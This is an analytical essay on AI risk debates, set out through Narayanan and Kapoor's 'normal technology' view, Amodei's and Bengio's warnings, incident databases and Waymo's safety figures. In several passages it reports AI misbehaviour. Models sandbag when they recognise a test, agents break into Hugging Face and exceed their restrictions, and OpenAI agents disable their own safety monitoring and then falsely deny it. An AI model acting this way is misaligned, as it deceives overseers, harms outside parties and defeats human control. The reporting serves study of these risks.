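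This is why Narayanan and Kapoor's view differs from LeCun's "zero concerns". They criticised AI that doesn't work as advertised in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, and they write that AI has already harmed journalism and the arts. They object only to treating AI as an exception that requires drastic measures. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. Gebru or Mitchell could support many such laws for the same reasons.

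### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful events, legal protection for outside researchers and better defences for critical infrastructure. The alternative, nonproliferation, would keep powerful models in few hands through licences or bans on open models.

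Researchers who hold this view have two main objections to nonproliferation. It is hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It also leaves many products dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

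Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help whether or not AI ever becomes uncontrollable, but they admit that some would not. Open models give more people the means to defend themselves, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend cautious support for open models and say that governments should be ready to change course. That is reasonable if governments are likely to have time to change course, but nobody can recall an open model after its release.

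Helen Toner is more worried but reaches a similar conclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that misuse of advanced AI could be catastrophic but thinks a serious attempt to restrict access would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed with them about slow effects on jobs but thought that the dangers from hackers and biological weapons could justify extraordinary government action. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that their case on misuse had never rested on slow adoption, since a criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new model. In their view, the danger depends on whether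 a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the precedent of software that automatically searches for security flaws. Anyone could download these tools, which have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used them to repair their own systems, and governments never had to ban them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also say that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

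They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures are sometimes justified. But if open models are only months behind the best closed ones, restrictions give defenders a few months, which help only if defenders use them to prepare.

The weakness of relying on resilience is that governments may not prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, because it needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. Resilience also moves much of the cost from the company that builds a model to the hospitals and schools that must defend themselves against the model's users. They note that it spares AI companies the costs of restriction, which many people would see as a fault unless the companies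 paid in some other way.

### Is the claim too safe?

People have also complained that the thesis is almost tautological, because if electricity counts as normal, it is hard to see what would not. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their 2025 guide that the view seems obvious only to people who already hold it, and that those who expect superintelligence find their own view just as obvious. They also said that readers nudged towards the view by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might not quite understand it, since the argument from slow adoption is meant to hold however fast the methods improve.

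The reply shows that the two views conflict, but not what evidence would count against the view that the risks are ordinary. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. That exception makes the claim harder to refute, but the original essay contains some testable predictions. One is that organisations will not rush to use AI for highly consequential tasks. Another is that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

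A critic who writes as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the label from the other direction and treats it as a rhetorical change from *AI Snake Oil*. The word "normal" makes one reader feel safe and another think resistance is pointless, so it is a poor name for a view that calls for a lot of new regulation.

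### The evidence from 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents directly tested this view. Many security specialists saw nothing new in them. Experts told Johnson (2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*) that familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks from language models. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed faulty test environments that years-old standards would have prevented.

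In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree that known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't consider the problem solved, because more capable agents will need better controls that nobody has developed yet. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

They also list what they got wrong in 2025. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one field, such as cybersecurity, while lagging in others.

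These are serious corrections. OpenAI's agents had no customers when they broke into Hugging Face, so slow adoption could not have delayed the harm. The paperclip robot example also looks weaker, because although the agents misbehaved in an early test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, the test itself harmed outsiders.

Kapoor and Narayanan defend their view by saying that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. This supports their expectation that change will be gradual, with warnings along the way. However, we know only about the incidents that someone discovered, and a warning is useful only if companies respond to it.

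Their earlier optimism about cybersecurity is harder to defend. In 2025 they wrote that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders. They now think it plausible that better agents will upset that balance, and they call for urgent action. A wave of critical security flaws followed the next month, including some in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as when the cyber risks of AI models "started to materialize". He also thinks the strain on emergency responders "seems like the system working", since more people and money were going into repairs. Resilience may be succeeding there, but it is taking a lot of labour and money.

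The economic predictions have been more accurate. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor could cite his own evidence that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Businesses have adopted AI unevenly, which also fits their account. Stanford economists found falling employment among software developers, but this would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected heavy job losses in some occupations.

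They have had to take rapid progress in AI's abilities more seriously. In the 2025 essay, they predicted that there would be few real-world mental tasks at which AI far outperforms people, as it does in chess. Research mathematics now looks like one of those tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI has effects, and they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones.

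Mathematics fits that distinction because a computer can check a proof. Open-ended research is harder to judge. When the group had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The group plans to repeat the test with newer models. If agents start to pass, that would be an early sign of the kind of self-improvement that Narayanan acknowledges could make the framework wrong.

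## The view that rising capabilities make the risks understated

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the self-improvement that could prove Narayanan wrong has begun. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its own successors.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton share his alarm, though Bengio doesn't support all of his remedies. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the New York Times that year that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2026 many researchers at the leading AI companies also issued public warnings.

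Researchers who hold this view think the harm so far makes the risk look smaller than it is, because each new system can do more than the ones that caused that harm, and safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. Few of them claim that today's chatbots do enormous harm.

### Why a good record may mislead

The argument begins with capability. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found that by late 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows in a year by a factor of

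2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

As systems become more capable, people give them more freedom to act. Bengio and colleagues say the damage an uncontrolled system could do depends on how critical the equipment around it is, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can lose money through an error that a chatbot could only make in a draft payment.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, expects companies to give work to software even where people would do it better, because software is cheap and doesn't complain. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), written in the week between jobs at Google and Anthropic, Carlini worries less about a single disaster than about a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people, who would lose only a few dollars each and so would hardly ever complain.

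Total harm can grow even as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose agents carry out 1 million tasks a day and make a serious error in one of every 1,000, for a total of 1,000 errors a day. A better model halves the error rate, so companies use it for 10 million tasks a day. The agents now make 5,000 serious errors a day, and each may do more harm because the agents have wider permissions.

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In one test, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, generated reasoning about whether it was being tested and whether to do badly on purpose so that it would be deployed. In other experiments, some models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Penalising such behaviour in training can instead teach a model to evade monitoring.

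The effect on a test's value can be large. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, a test exposes 90% of the dangerous ones, and every safe model passes. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test exposes only 18% of them, and the chance becomes

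0.082 ÷ (0.082 + 0.90) ≈ 8.4%

That is hardly better than the 10% before the test. The example assumes the worst case, since a model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would. Bengio and colleagues also caution that behaviour in these experiments may not carry over to ordinary use.

Finally, a safety record that depends on a model's incompetence is weak evidence about a competent successor. An airline's record is more informative, because tomorrow's flight will use the same type of aircraft as yesterday's. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini attended for Google, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini now says he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone.

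This is a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to give a system more power only after it has behaved well with less. Good behaviour is reassuring only if the reason for it will still apply when the system has more power. But the GPT-2 story is also evidence against early alarm. The people at that dinner who feared future models may have been right, but a government that restricted GPT-2 would not have prevented any harm.

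### Acting before the evidence is in

With every new model, governments face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. They give several reasons why evidence arrives late. Researchers can't reliably predict or explain what a new model does. Companies keep much of what they know private. Many of the people harmed are not customers, so a company loses little by not looking for the harm. By the time researchers finish a careful study, people may be using a different model.

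Their own assessment shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. They published it in February 2026, using research from before December 2025, and wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The assessment also concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, which it defines as a situation where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. That conclusion has held up better, since OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio calls such incidents a "real-world preview" of losing it.

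Suppose a rule against a possible danger would cost $1 billion in its first year, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and waiting a year would settle whether it is. If the rule would prevent all the harm, acting now is the better bet when the danger, if real, would do more than $10 billion of damage in that year. Faster progress increases the expected damage from waiting, because the systems that arrive during the year are more powerful. The calculation leaves out the chance that the rule is bad and legislators never repeal it.

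Acting too early can also gain time that researchers can't use well. In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently enough for researchers to learn how to make powerful agents safe. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, because current models show what can go wrong.

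Some measures are useful on either side of the dilemma because they produce evidence. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to let them in. Compulsory incident reports would also produce evidence, with little burden.

Bengio would go further and put the burden of proof on developers. In a September address, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences and compulsory liability insurance, and said developers must show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. Aviation already works this way, but aircraft makers know fairly well how to prove their products safe. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Taken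 strictly, the rule would stop the most advanced training until the science improves.

### Harms already on record

Much of the case concerns the future, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes harm that had happened by the end of 2025:

| Harm | What the evidence showed | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said someone had made such images of them | How common this is in schools |
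| Fraud | Executives had sent millions to criminals who used AI to impersonate someone | How often it happens, since embarrassed victims stay silent |
| Cyberattacks | One AI developer reported that attackers had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion | Whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI changed people's beliefs at least as well as non-experts did | How well this works outside the laboratory |
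| Jobs | Demand for early-career workers had fallen in some occupations, such as writing, with no effect on total employment | How large the effect will become |
| Dependence | A small share of people who use companion chatbots showed increased loneliness | The long-term effects |

The evidence on fake sexual images is the strongest, because a survey can find victims who never reported anything. The 2.2% is roughly 350 respondents. Most of the other evidence is individual cases, which show that a harm exists but not how common it is. Bengio and colleagues repeatedly say that systematic data are missing.

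The table therefore supports the claim that AI already does harm much better than the claim that the harm is growing faster than the safeguards. Reported incidents involving AI-generated content have risen steeply since 2021, but use has risen too, so the count alone can't show whether each use has become more dangerous. Safeguards against tricking a model into giving harmful answers had improved, but people could still sometimes get around them by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, and most such measures were voluntary.

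People with quite different views contributed to this assessment. Hinton was a senior adviser, but so were Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey, and Narayanan, and Kapoor was one of the writers. This mix probably helps explain why the assessment is more cautious in tone than Bengio's speeches. It also covers less than the 2025 edition, which dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues left these topics out to concentrate on dangers from the most capable models, and they say other efforts cover them. Gebru and Bender could fairly cite the change as an example of future risks taking space from present ones.

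### What the warnings of 2026 rest on

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement with 1,171 signatories, asks the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that countries and companies would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want the means to slow down but leave open when anyone should use them. They include company leaders as well as staff, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

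The statement's only evidence is that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Some signatories added their own reasons. Dawn Song of Meta cited two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which agents find and exploit flaws in real software. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating models at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". If experts keep underestimating progress, they should raise their forecasts, although people whose forecasts were about right have less reason to comment. Laura Weidinger, also of Google, compared AI with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor find that comparison reassuring, but she concluded from it that a technology that important needs to be introduced deliberately.

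Jacob Coxon's evidence comes from his three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on the stage of training in which a model acquires most of its abilities. When he resigned in September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed itself the only responsible developer (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

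A researcher in Coxon's position can testify to how a company behaves, but has no special knowledge of whether superintelligence would kill anyone. The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, may be more informative. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. This admission is more credible than a general warning because companies don't usually gain when a senior employee says such things.

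Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Nanda gave the estimate in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. It is at least a million times Ng's estimate of one in 10 million. Most of that gap must come from their assumptions about future systems, because no measurement of present systems could make two people who know the field differ by so much.

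Amodei's position has changed most visibly. In a January essay, he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language that resembled religion or science fiction, but wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September he wanted companies to slow down, because of the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He was struck that agents in the attack sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

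In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI improves itself. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed. This makes a single figure such as Nanda's hard to interpret without an assumption about how carefully people will act.

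### Witnesses with something to gain

Many of these warnings come from people whose employers sell the technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while it boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. A limit on speed could help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Anthropic also planned to tell investors that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is weak evidence of danger, because companies selling shares list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

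Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He objects mainly to the remedy of letting the industry regulate itself, and less to the warning. Bengio makes a similar distinction. He understands why people suspect a marketing stunt, but replies that many independent experts have confirmed how the agents behaved. He also tells governments not to accept the companies' excuse that they are trapped in a race, since the companies chose to enter it and could slow down.

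The companies' actions are some guide to how seriously they take their own warnings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed Amodei's call in September, and their companies both released new models that month, though OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate how far they need each other's agreement, The Jerusalem Post reports. A company that expected a catastrophe within a year would presumably give up more, though its leaders might also believe that rivals would take its place, the reasoning Coxon complained about.

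### How far the trend reaches

Amodei's forecast for the next 6 to 12 months extrapolates from one incident and a rate of progress. If the length of tasks that agents can handle kept doubling every seven months, it would grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months and 3.3 in twelve. Amodei believes that progress has sped up since the summer. If the doubling time fell to three months, task length would grow sixteenfold in a year. But task length doesn't measure damage, so we can't tell from these figures whether an agent that can do longer tasks could get from Hugging Face's servers to the whole internet.

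The forecast also assumes that developers don't make agents better behaved and that defenders don't improve enough to stop harmful agents. Both groups have strong reasons to try after July, and defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The advances of 2026 make an early slowdown look less likely, but still possible.

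The forecast has a deadline of September 2027. If nothing of the kind has happened by then, sceptics will say that Amodei exaggerated, and he will be able to answer that companies took precautions because of warnings like his. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what agents were capable of that year and what stopped them, which embedded evaluators could record.

### Products and prototypes

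LeCun or Bender could also object that much of this doesn't concern products people use. Nanda's estimate is about extinction, Coxon's warning is about superintelligence, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. None of this shows that a hospital's transcription program or a bank's chatbot is more dangerous than it seems.

The best answer is Carlini's, which ranks the dangers by how much models would have to improve to cause them. Carlini wrote in March 2025 that personalised scam emails on a huge scale needed hardly any improvement, mass surveillance probably needed a little, and mass unemployment needed quite a lot. Machines seizing control would take even more. Unreliable systems were already screening tenants and job applicants, and those rejected had no way to find out why. Carlini wants people who worry about these present harms and people who worry about extinction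 to stop fighting each other, since both are concerned about what happens when companies rely on powerful systems that nobody fully understands.

The arrangement helps to sort the warnings, but evidence for one danger isn't evidence for another. For example, the wrongful rejection of a tenant doesn't show whether a future model will resist shutdown, and a trial of mass surveillance wouldn't show that extinction is likely.

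Still, a prototype can quickly become a product. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that at the current pace, new models that significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment will appear every couple of weeks. A hospital that tests a transcription program in January may be using a different model by March, with the same name and supplier. Nanda's 10% does not help the hospital decide whether to buy the program, but the argument about safety records applies, because the January results describe a system the hospital no longer uses unless staff repeat the tests after each change of model.

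## What records of accidents and misuse can show

The hospital could also check three public collections for what has gone wrong with similar programs elsewhere. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories automatically. Researchers at MIT run the AI Incident Tracker, which sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by kind and severity of harm. All three are good evidence that AI systems harm people in many different ways, but they are much less useful for working out how often this happens.

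### How an event becomes an incident

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news story, court filing or other public document. An editor files it as a report under an existing incident or a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. As a rule of thumb, the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They don't rule on whether an allegation is true, so many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

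If a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, the event counts as a near harm because an outsider prevented the loss. A robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked. Errors that stay inside a test don't count either. A later lawsuit or recall is added to the original entry, so heavy press coverage of one crash shouldn't increase the total.

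The OECD's system relies much less on human judgment. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a "hazard" that could plausibly lead to one, or neither. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The monitor may therefore count a scandal several times if it keeps returning to the news.

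The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can sort events loosely, as its entries dated 1 December 2026 show. It lists as a hazard a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values. It also combines in one incident a test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and a real attack on Canadian government networks. The real attack apparently has its own entry too. The AI Incident Database would normally leave out the test because it harmed nobody.

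Even in a carefully edited database, a count of incidents doesn't measure total harm, because incidents differ enormously in size. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and one for scammers who reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. It also has one entry each for a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated, and for an Arizona college ceremony where a name-reading system skipped some of the graduates.

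### Current totals

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, up 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022. Editors have since added entries faster, with 101 from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, up 210 from the end of July.

The OECD's figures are much larger. Its monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, the highest monthly figure up to then. By 1 December it held about 19,533 entries, including hazards. That was roughly 600 more than three weeks earlier, or 28 a day.

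The kinds of harm have changed too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems' lack of ability fell. About half of all reported incidents now involve programs that generate images, voices or video. A language model classified the incidents. In *How is AI harming us?*, the team says it has spot-checked the labels but not yet validated them systematically.

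Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The counts for each country also depend partly on where editors choose to search. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of fake election videos there led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

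The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This corrects for the growth in coverage, but it doesn't measure safety. More stories about stock prices and new products would lower the share even if there were just as many scams.

### Why a count is not a rate

To find out whether a technology is becoming more dangerous, researchers need to know how much people use it and what fraction of the harm anyone reports. In an invented example, reported incidents double while use triples:

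| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 100 | 67 |
| Share of incidents that anyone reports | 50% | 25% |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 800 |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 200 | 267 |

A campaigner can say that incidents have doubled. A manufacturer can reply that the rate has fallen by a third. Both are describing reported incidents, and both have missed that the share reported has halved. The true rate is

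reported incidents ÷ (share reported × uses)

so it has changed by a factor of 2 ÷ (0.5 × 3), or 4/3, which is a rise of a third. If the share reported had doubled instead, from 50% to 100%, the same reports would mean that the true rate had fallen by two thirds.

Nobody knows whether the share of AI incidents that get reported has risen or fallen. Greater press scrutiny should have raised it, but scams with cloned voices may now be so common that local papers no longer report them, which would lower it. There is also no agreed unit for measuring how much AI is used, since a mile in a robotaxi, a conversation with a chatbot and a decision about a welfare payment can't sensibly be added together.

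A survey of organisations avoids part of this problem because it has a known number of respondents. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders outside China whether their organisations had had any AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said yes. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, so the affected organisations seem to have had more incidents. The survey depends on managers noticing a failure and being willing to admit it.

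Better records make it possible to track the rate of harm, as in aviation. US law requires the industry to report incidents, as the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* notes, and airlines know how far they fly, so deaths per passenger mile can be calculated. That rate has fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Booth reports that the EU's AI Act and a Californian law also require AI developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

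### Driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis have the best safety record of any AI system in wide use, in the sense that outsiders can learn the most from it. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, so the reduction is

1 − 0.67 ÷ 3.77 ≈ 82%

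Over the whole distance, this works out at about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023.

The Waymo figure comes from crashes that the company must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. It includes every reported crash in which something touched the Waymo car and anyone was allegedly injured, regardless of fault. The figure for human drivers comes from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo adjusts this figure by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and by raising the number of crashes to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

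The second adjustment favours Waymo, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without it, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The city matters more, with a reduction of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the estimated human rate in San Francisco is nearly three times as high. Waymo admits that under-reporting may differ between cities, so some of that gap could come from differences in reporting rather than in how often people crash.

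Any estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the alternative. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less helpful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver. Waymo says there are no public mileage figures that would allow a comparison with taxis or with sober, attentive drivers.

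There is also little data on the worst outcomes. Waymo reports about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had nearly 60, a 95% reduction. That is a large difference, but it doesn't show much about deaths alone. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, and even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that the cars prevent them.

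Peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's method, but the papers come from the company's own research programme. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have also compared insurance claims, which are a different kind of record, but as a joint project this is not fully independent either. The best safeguard is that Waymo publishes the data behind its results, including the mileage and the official number of each crash report, so anyone who distrusts the company can repeat the calculation with a different baseline.

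Crash records can miss safety problems, as events in November 2026 showed. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

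The 82% figure is irrelevant to the freeway ban because Waymo's human baseline excludes freeways. An incident that injures nobody wouldn't change the injury rate anyway. The AI Incident Database was more useful here, though it can't produce a rate. It already had an entry, dated April 2026, for Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Other entries describe a Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio and one that reportedly got in the way of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo's crash data wouldn't include a death caused by an ambulance delay.

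A regulator therefore needs both injury rates, which are the better guide to whether the cars should be on city streets, and lists of odd events, which are better for finding a particular fault before it kills someone.

### Agents without a denominator

No company publishes anything similar for general-purpose agents. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Nobody can say whether 19 is a lot without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, though OpenAI presumably has a good idea of that number.

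There is also no human baseline. Contractors sometimes exceed their instructions too, but nobody has counted how often they do so on comparable tasks. But when an agent breaks into somebody's computer during a test, practically all of the harm is additional, because there would have been no test without the agent.

Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and work inside the company (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police later marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal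 evaluations.

The report covers only evaluations and internal use, not what Claude did for customers, who run it on their own accounts and may never look through the logs. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will also find more cases than one that doesn't, and so will look more dangerous. This is one reason Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare safety.

Disclosure was slow. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, and the last four were made public in October. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The Philadelphia police also objected to the two-month delay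 in detecting and reporting the false tip.

Such delays also distort trends. If companies take about four months to publish, then in December a lack of cases from October and November would be very weak evidence of a decline.

The victims can be quicker to report an incident. In late October, AI agents being tested at Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch published its own account by mid-November. But Epoch studies AI, so it was well placed to recognise what had happened. A small charity might not have noticed the agents, or might have blamed a human hacker.

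Detection can also fail because an agent with enough access may be able to interfere with the evidence of what it did. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The two cases OpenAI found can't be used to work out how many it missed.

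Australia has responded by planning an AI safety regulator that will require rapid incident reports, according to the OECD. This should shorten the delays, at least for incidents that the developer knows about. Researchers won't be able to calculate an incident rate from the reports unless the regulator also asks how much the agents are used.

### Harms that leave no record

Incident databases are best at recording harms that happen at a particular moment, to someone who notices and whom a journalist can interview. Deepfakes fit this description because a fake video has to reach an audience to do its damage, and it is usually obvious that AI made it. This may be one reason generated images, voices and video account for half the incidents.

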